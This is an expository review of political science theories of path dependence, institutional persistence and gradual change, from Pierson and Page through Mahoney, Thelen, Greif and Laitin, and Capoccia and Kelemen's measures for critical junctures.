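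Politics is also dense with institutions. Laws bind people who dislike them, and moving to another country to avoid them is expensive. Pierson counts public policies as institutions, since a pension law shapes behaviour just as a constitution does. People respond by training for particular jobs, forming relationships and even adopting identities that suit the existing rules. Political scientists often call these investments sunk costs, but Pierson dislikes the term because economists use it for money that is already spent and should not affect present decisions. A civil servant who has learned the pension rules, however, still uses that knowledge every day and would have to replace it if the rules changed.

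Pierson also argues that groups can use political authority to gain more of it. A group that wins office by a small margin can change the electoral law, the courts or the rules for unions in its own favour, and win more easily next time. After enough rounds, its opponents may stop trying. An observer would then see little open conflict and might mistake a very unequal distribution of power for consent. Neither Arthur nor North described this source of path dependence, which James Mahoney distinguished from the economists' explanations at about the same time. Such an arrangement can persist without becoming more useful to people in general, as long as it becomes more useful to those who can change the rules.

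The last of the four is opacity. A firm can use prices and profits to judge whether a decision worked. A government that raises the school leaving age may wait twenty years for the results and then disagree with its critics about what caused them. Pierson draws on psychological research to argue that people in such circumstances notice evidence that fits their existing beliefs and filter out the rest. They also share those beliefs with others, which makes them hard to abandon. Political ideas can therefore be path dependent, just as parties and laws can.

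### Why reversal is harder

Pierson argues that politics is less likely than markets to correct bad choices, partly because competition and learning are weaker. A badly run pension agency has no rival to take its customers, although elections and rivalry between states exert some pressure. Even when officials learn that a scheme is failing, they have to overcome the arrangements people have built around it.

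Politicians also have short time horizons. In 1981 David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, declined to deal with the long-term finances of Social Security, the American state pension, saying he did not want to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. Leaving a path usually means spending money and losing votes now for benefits that arrive after the next election. Voters and interest groups can make politicians care about later years, but Pierson doubts they do so as reliably as investors make companies care about them.

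Finally, the rules of politics favour the status quo. People who write a constitution or set up an agency expect their opponents to hold power some day, so they make their work difficult to undo, even if this limits their own power too. Sometimes they limit their own power deliberately. A king who lets parliament control taxation can no longer seize his subjects' wealth at will, so they become more willing to invest. The United States requires large majorities to amend its constitution, and the European Union requires unanimity for some decisions.

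Rules that make institutions hard to change also make them last, but they are not an example of increasing returns. A two-thirds requirement is the same obstacle every year, so by itself it would lower the hazard rate to a new constant level, whereas increasing returns should make the rate fall over time. Pierson reasonably presents the rules as intensifying path dependence, but evidence that a constitution is hard to amend does not show that it has become harder to replace.

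### Would markets correct the mistake?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attacked both David's history and the theory behind it. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they examined typing experiments and ergonomic studies and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout. In a 1956 test for the US General Services Administration, for example, typists gained more from extra training on QWERTY than from retraining on Dvorak. If Liebowitz and Margolis are right, David's theory could still explain why the typewriter industry settled on one layout and stayed with it, but he would lose his best example of an industry keeping an inferior one.

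Their theoretical objection, in *Typing Errors* (*Reason*, 1996), is to the claim that people become stuck with choices that are no longer appropriate. They accept path dependence in the weaker sense. In a 1995 article they had argued that being stuck in this way matters only when it is remediable, meaning that somebody could feasibly have done better, or could do better now. If everyone chose as well as the information allowed, it is misleading in their view to call the result inefficient, even if hindsight shows that another path was better.

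They also argued that remediable mistakes are rare, because someone can usually profit from preventing them. In the example above, where B would have been worth 95 to the thirtieth buyer, a company that owned B could have paid the first buyer a little over 2 to choose it. The second buyer would then have chosen B without payment. Patents would let the company keep the later profits, and investors would lend against those profits. Arthur's model excludes this by assuming that nobody owns either technology or can set its price.

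Laboratory evidence gives the critics some support. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested in 2009 whether people in experimental markets would stay with an inferior product, and found no case in which they did. But laboratory participants have not spent years learning a skill that switching would make useless. The dispute over the keyboard's history also continues. In *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) still blame David's article for two common misconceptions about the keyboard.

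Pierson largely leaves the dispute about markets to economists and replies with two other arguments. First, knowing about a mistake that nobody could have avoided may not help a policymaker, but it helps a historian explain why two countries differ. Second, many of the gains from increasing returns go to people other than the investor. The first firms in Silicon Valley could not charge later ones for the pool of engineers and suppliers they had helped to create, so no investor had sufficient reason to subsidise the best location.

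Pierson's most important reply to Liebowitz and Margolis is that their argument hardly applies to institutions. Nobody can patent a good constitution and collect the extra income it brings over the next century. The property rights and capital markets that are supposed to correct mistakes are themselves institutions, and some countries never developed them. Pierson notes that Liebowitz and Margolis did not cite North. He is more convincing than they are about institutions, but his reply shows only that the market remedy is missing. Governments, courts and voters may provide other remedies, which will be adequate in some cases and not in others.

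### Are increasing returns necessary or sufficient?

Liebowitz and Margolis doubted that path dependence did much harm. In *Path Dependence* (2006), the complexity theorist Scott Page questioned whether increasing returns caused it. He separated two claims that writers often confuse: that today's outcome depends on earlier outcomes, and that the long-run pattern depends on them, which he called equilibrium dependence. Only the first claim is true of an urn where each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour. Every draw affects the next, but the shares of the two colours always end up equal.

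Page uses an urn example to show that increasing returns are not sufficient for equilibrium dependence. The urn starts with one maroon ball and two brown balls. Drawing maroon adds one ball of each colour, which raises maroon's share from 33% to 40%. Drawing brown in the first round adds two brown balls, which raises brown's share from 67% to 80%, and later brown draws add more and more. Drawing either colour makes that colour more likely to be drawn again, but brown always takes over the urn.

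Page thinks petrol cars were like the brown balls. Steam, electric and petrol cars all became cheaper and more convenient as more people used them. But petrol was easy to carry in a can to the farms where many Americans lived, and he thinks it would win almost every time if history ran again. Arthur had thought that petrol gained a small lead between 1896 and 1898 because of one or two temporarily better designs, and that steam might have done as well with equal development. Both agree that petrol had increasing returns, but they disagree about how large its initial advantages were, which only evidence about early cars and roads could settle.

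This is a serious problem for claims about critical junctures. A researcher who shows in detail how a pension scheme or a party reinforces itself has not established that a rival could have won. The researcher also needs evidence about the rivals at the time, including how much they too would have gained from being adopted.

Page uses an urn with balls of four colours to show that path dependence does not require increasing returns. Drawing a red ball adds a maroon one, and drawing a maroon ball adds a red one. Green and brown are paired in the same way. A colour's share of the urn falls each time it is drawn, so no colour has increasing returns. Yet the combined share of red and maroon behaves exactly like the share of one colour in a Polya urn and can settle at any value. The colours in each pair are complements, as a law and the agency that enforces it may be.

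This example is less of a problem for Pierson. If each pair is counted as a single option, the example does show increasing returns, and both Pierson and North had stressed that institutions reinforce one another in sets. The disagreement is also partly about terminology, since Pierson uses "path dependence" in the narrow sense, while Page uses it for any process in which the order of past events can matter.

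The Polya urn is not path dependent by Page's definition. If it holds eight red balls and two black, the odds for future draws are the same whatever order the balls went in. Pierson is right that an early draw shifts the likely final share more than a late one, but the urn is a poor model for a history in which the order of events matters. For example, if a country builds a professional civil service before it gives everyone the vote, the result may differ from doing them in the reverse order.

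Page thinks scholars have paid too little attention to negative externalities, in which one choice makes others less valuable. A person who has learned QWERTY gains little from learning a second layout, and each new QWERTY typist makes rival layouts less useful. In Page's model, if buying one machine made it more attractive to other buyers without making its rival less attractive, people would eventually buy both. History therefore matters in the long run only when one choice makes another less attractive.

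Page takes a political example, American health insurance, from the political scientist Jacob Hacker. Wage controls during the Second World War stopped firms from competing for workers with higher pay, but let them offer better benefits. Many began to provide health insurance, unions came to expect it, and the health system grew up around employers. Each step made insurance through an employer more attractive and made it harder for individuals to buy their own. Budgets and political attention have the same effect more generally, because a government that devotes them to one programme cannot use them for another.

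### Bounded change

Page also relies on the ergodic theorem. It applies to any system that has a finite number of possible states, fixed rules for moving between them, and a route, however improbable, from every state to every other. The long-run pattern of such a system is the same wherever it starts. Young's model of conventions meets these conditions as long as people occasionally choose at random, so no convention in it lasts forever. The Polya urn does not meet them because the number of balls keeps growing.

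Page acknowledges that a system may take so long to reach its long-run pattern that the theorem has no practical importance. But the theorem still implies that anyone who says a critical juncture has settled something for good must identify a change in the rules or a move that has become impossible, not just difficult. Increasing returns, as Pierson describes them, are not enough, because they only make moves more difficult.

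In the abstract of his article, Pierson calls some courses of action "almost impossible to reverse", but in the last part he answers the objection that path dependence makes the social world look frozen. Although he grants that Arthur's urns settle down and then essentially stop changing, he writes that permanent freezing "hardly is credible" in societies. He calls the change that continues after a juncture bounded, because some options that were once open have closed and past commitments affect which new ones appear. These limits last until something "erodes or swamps" the mechanisms of reproduction.

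Knowing how an institution sustains itself therefore gives some idea of what could end it. QWERTY depends on people's typing skills, so it would lose its hold if they dictated everything instead. A pension scheme that pays today's retired people from today's wages depends on having enough workers, so a long fall in the birth rate would weaken it. Scholars often wait until after a turning point to attribute it to an outside shock. Pierson expects a shock to matter when it disrupts the particular mechanism that kept the old arrangement going, which is a more useful claim because a researcher can state it in advance. Similarly, unless researchers say beforehand where the bounds of "bounded" change are, almost any change short of collapse will seem to fall within them.

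In a footnote Pierson adds that governments can sometimes force a "jump" from one path to another. Because they can punish people who do not comply, they can make everyone move at once, which might never happen in a market. His example is Britain's adoption of the metric system. Sweden's change to driving on the right is a clearer one, since British road signs still give distances in miles. In both cases the main difficulty was getting people to switch together. Pierson doubts that governments will often be willing or able to force a change when the switching costs themselves are high, and he regards fundamental reform in well-established political systems as very rare. Still, the footnote qualifies his account of power, because the authority that one group uses to entrench itself can also move a whole country off its path if whoever holds it is willing to accept the switching costs.

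## 1999 to 2010: what keeps institutions in place and how they change slowly

Pierson explained persistence mainly by increasing returns, but institutions can last for other reasons. People may keep a monarchy because they think it is right, and landowners may keep a system of forced labour because they command the police. Around 2000 several scholars classified these reasons and asked what would make each one stop applying. Others argued that the theory exaggerated how much stays the same, and collected cases of institutions that kept their names and most of their rules but came to do something quite different.

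### Chains of events and patterns that repeat

The American sociologist James Mahoney (2000), in *Path dependence in historical sociology*, defined path dependence more strictly than Pierson had. A contingent event must start the sequence, and what follows must be close to automatic. *Path dependency and contingency* (2012), a post on the blog Understanding Society, quotes his rule that "prior historical conditions" must not explain the starting event. A contingent event can still have causes, as long as nobody could have predicted it from what social scientists know about the circumstances.

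The rule usefully stops researchers from crediting a juncture with outcomes that antecedent conditions, such as the power of Brazil's landowners, had already determined. But whether a process counts as path dependent then depends on the state of social science, since a better theory of landowners could turn a contingent event into a predictable one. The American political scientist Kathleen Thelen raised another objection in her 2003 paper *Institutions and Social Change*. She called Mahoney's definition the most precise available and therefore the most restrictive. If the later steps are nearly automatic, only a shock from outside could change the path.

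Mahoney divided path-dependent sequences into self-reinforcing ones, which reproduce the same pattern, and reactive ones, in which each event provokes a different one. He took an example of a reactive sequence from Jack Goldstone's history of British industrialisation. People short of firewood burned coal, and miners who had exhausted the shallow seams dug deeper. Water flooded the deeper mines, so in 1712 Thomas Newcomen built a steam engine to pump it out. Better engines made coal cheaper, cheaper coal made iron cheaper, and eventually engineers could build railways. The outcome was very different from the firewood shortage that began the sequence, and no step along the way became more attractive with use in the way that QWERTY did.

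A reactive sequence can easily break off before it is complete. If a sequence has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about a 35% chance of happening. Historians can easily overlook this because they already know how the sequence ended.

### Four reasons an institution lasts

For self-reinforcing sequences, Mahoney distinguished four grounds on which an institution may persist, and each implies a different way for it to end.

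| Ground | Why the institution continues | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | People expect changing it to cost them more than keeping it | Stronger competition, or learning that an alternative would pay better |
| Function | It does something that a larger system needs | A shock that changes what the system needs |
| Power | An elite benefits from it and can defend it | The elite weakens, or the people it dominates grow stronger |
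| Legitimacy | People believe it is right or proper | Their beliefs change |

The rule of the road persists because it is useful, and Sweden switched sides when the benefits of changing came to outweigh the drawbacks. A hereditary monarchy may persist because people see it as legitimate, in which case a loss of respect would threaten it but a cheaper way of choosing a head of state would not. Many institutions persist for more than one reason. If landowners both profit from forced labour and persuade their workers that it is natural, a change in the workers' beliefs may not be enough to end it.

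Function is the weakest of the four explanations, because a system's need for something doesn't make anybody supply it. Sarigil, in *Showing the path to path dependence*, argues that the list should also include habit. A habit would presumably end when something interrupted the routine, even if nobody's interests or beliefs had changed.

Mahoney put power at the centre of *The Legacies of Liberalism* (2001), his study of five Central American countries. In the 19th century, Liberal politicians in all five wanted to turn communal and church land into private property and export more coffee. In Guatemala and El Salvador they quickly and harshly broke up the land of Indian villages, which helped create large estates. They also built up armies and rural police that made villagers work on the estates. Costa Rica's governments moved more gradually, and many small farmers kept or acquired land.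 In Honduras and Nicaragua, foreign intervention, above all by the United States, cut the reforms short.

By the middle of the 20th century, Guatemala and El Salvador had harsh military rule, Costa Rica was becoming a stable democracy, and Honduras and Nicaragua had dictatorships of an older, more personal kind. In Guatemala, coffee estates funded the state and the state supplied them with labour, so each sustained the other. The later events were reactions to earlier ones. Reformers took power in 1944 and began redistributing land in 1952. In 1954 the CIA organised a coup that removed them, with the support of landowners and much of the army.

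Mahoney argued that the Liberal presidents had real alternatives. That is easier to believe of Guatemala than of Costa Rica. Costa Rica had few Indian villages to break up and too few workers to fill large estates, so a president who wanted to copy Guatemala might have failed. An explanation based on power fits the end of military domination better. El Salvador made peace in 1992 and Guatemala in 1996, after long civil wars in which rebels had become strong enough to bargain.

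### Power that survives a change of regime

Elites can keep the institutions they favour after losing office. *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) presents a model of how they do this. The model distinguishes formal power, which comes from political rules such as the right to vote, from informal power, which people get by spending money and effort on lobbying, bribery or armed men. In the model, landowners want an economy that represses labour because it gives them higher rents, while workers want a free labour market.

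In a simplified version, the landowners get their way in a given year if

a × s ≥ d + u

Here s is the landowners' spending, a is the informal power they get from each unit of it, d is the extra formal power that workers have under democracy (zero under a dictatorship), and u is the workers' luck that year. The landowners spend until another unit would cost as much as they expect to gain from it. They reach that point at the same value of a × s − d under either regime, so they spend d/a more under democracy.

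Suppose that each unit of spending buys 2 units of power and that democracy gives the workers 6. The landowners then spend 3 more units to buy 6 units of power, which leaves their chance of keeping repressive labour laws unchanged and the workers no better off. Acemoglu and Robinson call a democracy that survives but serves an elite in this way a captured democracy.

The offset is exact only if the price of informal power is constant and the prize remains worth the extra spending. If d is large enough, the landowners are better off giving up. The number of landowners also matters. In Acemoglu's *Political Economy Lecture 9* (2019), M landowners share L units of land equally. If there are 1,000 units and repression adds 2 to the rent on each unit, ten landowners gain 200 apiece, but a hundred gain only 20. Each landowner pays for their own lobbying while all share the result, so a small group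 will usually lobby harder.

The southern United States is the main example in Acemoglu and Robinson's *The Persistence and Change of Institutions in the Americas*. Slavery ended in 1865 and black men gained the vote, but the planters kept most of the land. They and their allies used violence, poll taxes and literacy tests to stop black people voting, and passed laws that made it hard for workers to leave. The South kept its cheap farm labour well into the 20th century. Latin American countries also frequently changed their political rules without changing who prospered. The Dominican Republic had 15 constitutions between 1844 and 1896, as Acemoglu (2009) notes in *Marshall Lectures 1*.

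In this model, institutions persist without increasing returns. The landowners have to pay again every year, so in Stinchcombe's terms their interest in cheap labour is a constant cause. If the workers' luck is drawn independently each year, the landowners' chance of losing also stays the same, however long they have been winning. These historical cases illustrate the model but do not test it, because they were chosen to fit it.

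### Change without rupture

Thelen and her colleagues studied how the effects of rules can change while the rules stay in place, the reverse of the Southern planters' case, in which an outcome survived changes to the rules around it. Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010) opens with the House of Lords, the unelected chamber of Britain's parliament. The Labour Party, founded in 1900, wanted to abolish it and had several chances to. Instead, governments cut its powers in 1911, added members appointed for life in 1958, and removed most of the hereditary members at the end of the 1990s. By 2006 *The Economist* was describing this former stronghold of the aristocracy as a defender of civil liberties.

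Mahoney and Thelen describe four kinds of gradual change, taken from a 2005 book by Wolfgang Streeck and Thelen. One is displacement, in which new rules replace old ones. This can happen suddenly, as in a revolution, or slowly, as in China, where market firms developed alongside state-controlled ones and drew people away from them.

Layering means adding new rules to old ones that remain in force. Social Democrats across Europe stopped conservatives from dismantling public pensions but could not stop them from adding voluntary private ones. Conservatives hoped that better-off workers would come to rely on the private schemes and lose interest in defending the public ones.

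Drift occurs when circumstances change and nobody updates the rules. From 1981 to 1990 the American federal minimum wage stayed at $3.35 an hour while prices rose by nearly half, so it lost about a third of its value without any vote to cut it. In Japan, the governing Liberal Democrats kept old electoral boundaries as people moved to the cities, which gave more weight to rural voters, who mostly supported the party.

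Conversion is the use of existing rules for a new purpose. In the early 1980s, France's Socialist government passed the Auroux laws to strengthen unions in the workplace. Employers used ambiguities in the laws to set up company-level bodies that competed with the unions and weakened them.

Drift is the greatest difficulty for claims about persistence. Studies of welfare states in the 1990s had found that few programmes suffered deep cuts, even under Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, accepted this for most American programmes but disputed the conclusion that social policy had been stable. Changes in work and family life had exposed people to new risks, and public programmes had mostly not adapted to cover them. Farrell (2005) explains in *Layering and Drift* that large American programmes are very hard to abolish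 because opponents can block a law at so many points. The same obstacles make programmes hard to update. A researcher who counted surviving programmes would therefore find stability even though the protection they gave was shrinking. Some writers on AI fear a similar gradual loss of human influence while institutions remain intact.

Drift need not go on indefinitely. Using evidence from American labour law, health care, welfare and disability insurance, Galvin and Hacker argued in 2019 that drift creates new interests and alliances, which sometimes win large reforms. The damage drift has already done limits what these groups can achieve.

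Mahoney and Thelen also try to predict which kind of change will occur, based on whether an institution's defenders can easily block change and how much discretion people have in interpreting or enforcing its rules.

| | Little discretion | Much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Defenders can easily block change** | Layering | Drift |
| **Defenders cannot easily block change** | Displacement | Conversion |

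The four kinds of change are more useful for describing what happened than for forecasting, because some cases do not fit the table. The minimum wage drifted even though the law left no discretion about the figure of $3.35. Mahoney and Thelen give as an example of conversion the clause of the American constitution that lets Congress regulate commerce among the states. Courts and legislators stretched it to cover labour rights in the 1930s and civil rights in the 1960s. But American politics has many veto points, so according to the table, one would expect drift there.

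### Why rules leave room

Mahoney and Thelen argue that most gradual change in institutions begins in the gap between a rule and its use. If rules were clear and everybody followed them, an institution could change only when somebody changed the rules. But nobody can write a rule that covers every future case. A law may grant unemployment benefit to people who are "actively seeking work", for instance, but an official still has to decide whether reading job advertisements once a week is enough.

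The people who enforce a rule are often not the people who wrote it. In 1964 opponents of the Civil Rights Act weakened the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency the act set up to deal with discrimination at work. Its officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, where judges read the law broadly. The United States ended up with one of the strongest affirmative action systems in the world. Lax enforcement can weaken a law. The effects of American workplace safety rules have varied greatly from one president to another, depending on how vigorously inspectors applied them.

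Rules also rely on unwritten understandings. In Kenya, people trusted a new system of land documents, and fraudsters exploited that trust by selling forged ones. Politicians could have suppressed the fraud but instead began offering to protect property in return for support. The formal system of property rights stayed in place while the documents became less reliable.

Even people who try to protect an institution from future threats may misjudge which threats it will face. Franklin Roosevelt financed Social Security from workers' contributions partly to stop populists from expanding it recklessly. Decades later, when the populists had gone, the same arrangement helped protect the program from conservatives who wanted to cut it.

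The political scientist Jack Knight expected ambiguity to decline as people wrote down informal rules. Mahoney and Thelen think it is permanent, because circumstances keep changing and people with opposed interests keep looking for openings. They seem right about any law that covers a large part of social life, though a very simple rule, such as driving on the right, leaves much less to argue about. An institution as complicated as a constitution could keep the same effect for centuries only if somebody kept interpreting it the same way.

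### German vocational training

Thelen's main case is the German system for training skilled workers. Thelen (2007) describes how it combines classes at a vocational school with practical training in a firm, to national standards that representatives of business and labour set together. Its core dates from an 1897 law that an authoritarian government passed to help small craftsmen and hold back the workers' movement, though the system looks like a bargain between modern industry and strong unions.

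In 1869 a new industrial code let anyone set up a workshop and take apprentices, and many masters used them as cheap labour. As the socialist movement grew, the imperial government came to see independent craftsmen as a conservative ally. The Handicraft Protection Law of 1897 made them join local chambers, which could limit the number of apprentices, set the length of training and bar firms that trained badly from taking apprentices. Historians disagree about the motive. Hal Hansen argues that the law was mainly an attempt to repair a failing market in skills. Unions had no part in it, and the Social Democrats voted against it.

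The law had large effects on groups it was not meant for. In Britain, unions of skilled workers tried to keep wages up by restricting apprenticeships, and employers fought them over it. German unions had little chance of doing this because the craft chambers already controlled training. Skilled German workers instead joined unions that covered whole industries. As late as 1913, about 80% of the Metalworkers' Union's members were skilled, and many had earned their certificates under the chambers. They had reason to seek a share in running the system rather than abolish it.

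Large engineering firms had a different grievance, which was that only the craft chambers could certify apprentices. From the 1890s, companies such as Siemens and MAN trained apprentices in their own workshops, often better than a craftsman could, but many parents preferred an apprenticeship that ended with a certificate. In 1908 two engineering associations founded a committee, known as DATSCH, to promote industrial training, and these firms campaigned for a parallel system with the same powers. This was layering, because the firms wanted to add to the craft system rather than replace it.

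After the First World War, unions and engineering firms came close to agreeing on joint regulation of all apprenticeships. Craftsmen opposed it because they relied on apprentices' cheap labour. Coal and steel companies also opposed it, since they needed fewer skilled workers and did not want unions involved, and no law passed. But many engineering firms adopted the standard descriptions and training courses that DATSCH wrote for each trade. The share of the metalworkers' collective agreements that covered apprentices rose from 2.6% in 1920 to 45.7% in 1930.

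The Nazis destroyed the unions but extended the training system, because they needed skilled workers for rearmament. From 1935 the chambers of industry could certify apprentices on equal terms with the craft chambers, and DATSCH's standards became compulsory. The number of apprentices taking the industrial examination rose from under 24,000 in 1937 to over 110,000 in 1939. Coal and steel companies, which had resisted common standards in the 1920s, now accepted them because the German Labour Front, a Nazi mass organisation, was trying to take control of training and the companies preferred to have their own chambers run it.

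Apprenticeships resumed after 1945 with little debate, and more than a million young people were registered as apprentices by October 1950. Employers told the occupying powers that self-government by business would guard against an overpowerful state. The unions demanded an equal say but did not question training in firms, and even defended it when a 1952 report to the American High Commissioner criticised German employers for relying on apprentices' cheap labour. A federal law of 1969 finally gave the unions a formal role throughout the system.

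Certified apprenticeship in firms thus survived two lost wars, a dictatorship and an occupation. Increasing returns explain part of this, since every certificate gave another worker a reason to value the system. But they do not explain how a law against the workers' movement became one of the unions' main sources of influence. Thelen explains that change through the industrial layer and the unions' later entry.

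It is less clear whether this change was gradual. *Punctuated Equilibria* (2013), an article in an Austrian historical journal, argues that the system took its modern form in three bursts between 1897 and 1937, each under a different regime. Thelen's own evidence partly supports this, because some of the largest steps came suddenly, with the law of 1897 and the Nazi government's measures from 1935. But those measures relied on trade descriptions and courses that engineers had written in the 1920s. The pace of change varied, and the fast periods built on work done during the slower ones.

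### Institutions that undermine themselves

Economists who study institutions with game theory have struggled to explain how institutions change slowly from within, because nobody gains by departing alone from a self-enforcing institution, such as the convention of driving on one side of the road. In *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*, Greif and Laitin (2004) answered that an institution can alter the conditions that make people comply with it. These conditions, which they call quasi-parameters, include wealth, group loyalties and the make-up of the population. People treat them as fixed from day to day, but the institution may change them over decades.

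An institution is self-reinforcing if the changes it causes widen the range of circumstances in which people will go on complying, and self-undermining if they narrow it. Medieval Genoa is an example of a self-undermining institution. From 1096 two powerful clans shared control of the city through elected consuls, and each kept the peace because it feared the other's soldiers. Peace increased trade, which made control of the city more valuable and gave each clan more reason to fight for it.

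Some invented numbers show why this was dangerous. Let the city be worth W, which the clans share equally while at peace. A clan that attacks takes everything with probability p and otherwise gets nothing, and fighting costs it 10 in either case. Attacking pays if

p > 1/2 + 10/W

As W grows from 60 to 200, the chance of winning that a clan needs before it will attack falls from 67% to 55%. A small, temporary advantage that would not have led to an attack before is then enough to start a war.

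After 1154, the threat from the Holy Roman Emperor, Frederick Barbarossa, kept Genoa's clans together while the city grew richer. Wars in Germany drew him away in 1164, and Genoa fell into a long civil war. The clans had kept the peace without an outside threat before 1154, but now they could not. In 1194 they agreed to hire an outsider each year as *podestà*, a governor with his own soldiers who would side against any clan that attacked. The clans would pay him only at the end of a successful term, so he had reason to keep the balance. This worked for some time, but each clan went on fortifying its houses, recruiting followers and teaching its members to avenge insults, until no podestà could hold them back.

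Venice had similar clans and a similar economy, but its rules gave families less reason to arm. All the important clans shared the profits of empire, and every clan was expected to help oppose any that tried to seize power. Venetians chose the doge, their head of state, by drawing a committee of 30 by lot from the Great Council and then holding nine more rounds of lots and nominations. No family could have more than one member on a committee. Clans gained little from building private followings under these rules, so clan loyalties weakened and the system became more secure. The republic lasted until Napoleon conquered it in 1797.

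In Greif and Laitin's account, an outside shock ended Genoa's peace in 1164, but the city could have withstood it a few decades earlier. A historian who looked only at 1164 would miss the gradual change that had left the city vulnerable. Greif and Laitin therefore expect institutional change to look sudden even when its causes have built up slowly, so a short open period may end a long process as well as start one.

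They also correct Pierson on pensions. A successful state pension lets people live longer and gives them less reason to have children who will support them. With more pensioners and fewer workers, each person can expect to get less from the scheme, so its returns fall. Increasing returns and growing political strength usually go together, but here political support may rise as returns fall, because pensioners become a larger share of the voters.

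Mahoney and Thelen object that nobody can tell in advance which conditions an institution will change. In Genoa, wealth and clan loyalty are easy to pick out with eight centuries of hindsight. However, Greif and Laitin also make forecasts, which can test the theory in a way that the Italian cases cannot. They expected the political division between Estonians and Russian speakers in Estonia to weaken as young Russian speakers assimilated, and tribal divisions in Nigeria to persist. Nigeria's federal government shared oil money among the states, so groups gained by claiming to be distinct and demanding a state of their own. The country had three regions soon after independence in 1960, 12 states by the end of the decade and 36 by 1996.

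### Can both theories be right?

Scholars of critical junctures have replied that gradual change supplements their model without refuting it, because they never claimed that all important change is sudden, and because layering adds new rules to an institution that must already exist. In 2016, Giovanni Capoccia credited Thelen and her colleagues with correcting earlier accounts of path dependence, but asked when gradual change is possible. Those who hold power can sometimes channel, delay or prevent it. An ambiguous rule helps challengers only if the people who control its interpretation leave room for a different reading.

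The reply is partly fair, but if every later change counts as a supplement, no amount of change could show that a juncture had stopped mattering. Comparing countries is a more demanding test. If countries that took different paths at a juncture later grow alike through gradual change, the juncture explains little about them now. It still explains something if they remain different in the respect it affected, however much else has changed.

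By that test, the law of 1897 was important for only part of what came later. It helps to explain why Germany kept certified apprenticeships in firms while Britain's declined into what critics at the time called "boy labour". The German unions' role in running apprenticeships took another seventy years to settle, and the law does not explain it.

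## 2007 to 2022: how to tell whether a period was a critical juncture

Comparing countries can show whether an old juncture still matters, as it did for Germany's law of 1897, but a researcher first has to decide which periods count as junctures. By the 2000s political scientists had found critical junctures in welfare policy, bank regulation, the causes of war and many other subjects, usually without saying what would have disqualified them. Capoccia and Kelemen complained in 2007 that many authors treated the juncture as a "deus ex machina" and carefully analysed only what came afterwards.

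### Choices that count for more than usual

Capoccia and Kelemen defined a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely to affect some outcome than before or after. The researcher has to name the outcome and the institution, because a period can be a critical juncture for one institution but not for another. Germany's political regime collapsed in 1945, for example, but its apprenticeships resumed with little debate.

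Whether a period was a critical juncture depends on which outcome we are trying to explain, as Germany in January 1933 shows. The historian Henry Ashby Turner studied the thirty days before Hitler became chancellor and concluded that about a dozen men decided what happened and could have decided otherwise. In his view it was already too late to restore full democracy, but the army could have set up a military regime. It could keep public order, many officers were hostile to Hitler, and the Nazi vote was falling. If Turner is right, January 1933 was a critical juncture for the kind of dictatorship Germany would have, but not for the survival of its democracy.

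The juncture must also be short compared with the process it starts. A decade might count if the outcome came a century later, but not if it came the following year. Absolute length also matters, because the longer an open period lasts, the more likely old constraints are to return or new ones to appear. The periods of labour incorporation that Collier and Collier compared lasted up to 23 years, which is rather long by this standard.

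Capoccia and Kelemen exclude tipping points from critical junctures. At a tipping point, a cause that has built slowly passes a threshold and produces sudden change. Genoa's civil war of 1164 would probably be one, since growing wealth had been weakening the peace between the clans for decades. Somebody might have prevented the war that year, but the pressure would have kept rising. The distinction is hard to apply close to a threshold, because a small action can matter a great deal there. A researcher has to ask whether a different choice would have changed the outcome or only delayed it.

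Capoccia and Kelemen also doubt that politics works like Arthur's model of competing technologies. Arthur imagined drivers on an island settling on one side of the road because of accidents such as dogs running in front of cars. Capoccia and Kelemen reply that in politics a few powerful people usually make the decisive choices, so a researcher should find out who those people were and what else they could have done.

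### Why count near misses?

Because the definition is about choices, the old arrangement can survive a critical juncture. Capoccia and Kelemen count a period as one if people seriously considered a change and rejected it while the outcome was highly uncertain.

Their main reason is selection bias. Suppose that ten democracies suffered bank failures and street fighting, and four of them collapsed. Someone who studied only those four would find bank failures and street fighting in every case and might conclude that they destroy democracies. Comparing the four with the six survivors would show that something else made the difference. In a 2005 book on Europe between the wars, Capoccia compared democracies that survived with some that did not, and found that decisions by governing politicians had helped save several of the survivors. Such cases are not fully independent, however, because politicians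 who faced fascist parties in the 1930s knew what had happened in Italy in 1922.

A historian can imagine an alternative to almost anything, so near misses could become too easy to find. Capoccia and Kelemen therefore recommend changing as little of the record as possible. The alternative should be one that the people involved could have chosen, and that they discussed and narrowly rejected. The historian should also avoid predicting its effects so far ahead that other things would have changed too. Evidence about such alternatives often exists, because a cabinet may leave as many papers about a plan it rejected as about one it adopted.

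### Probability jump and temporal leverage

Two historians may both make a good case that their own period was the critical one. To compare such claims, Capoccia and Kelemen proposed two measures. The probability jump is the rise in the chance of the outcome, and it counts for more if the outcome ends up close to certain. Temporal leverage is how long the juncture's effects last compared with the juncture itself. They suggest one way of combining the two:

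criticalness = (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁ / T₀)

P₀ is the lowest chance of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ is the chance afterwards. T₀ is the length of the juncture, T₁ is the time from its end to the outcome, and ln is the natural logarithm. P₀ includes the juncture itself so that near misses can receive a positive score. If a monarchy has a 95% chance of surviving before a revolt, 30% at its height and 95% afterwards, the jump is 65 points, even though the chance of survival is the same after the revolt as before it.

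In an invented example, a coalition spends six months negotiating a pension law. The talks raise the chance of the country having a state pension scheme thirty years later from 20% to 70%. The probability jump is 50 percentage points, the temporal leverage is 60, and the score is about 1.5. Twenty-nine years after the talks, a month-long budget dispute ends with a vote to keep the scheme, which raises its chance of lasting the final year from 90% to 99%. That vote scores only about 0.2, even though it comes much closer to the outcome and makes it almost certain.

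The logarithm stops distant events from scoring highest merely because they are distant. If the outcome came sixty years after the talks instead of thirty, with the same probabilities, the score would rise only from 1.5 to about 1.8. If it came six months after the talks, the score would be zero.

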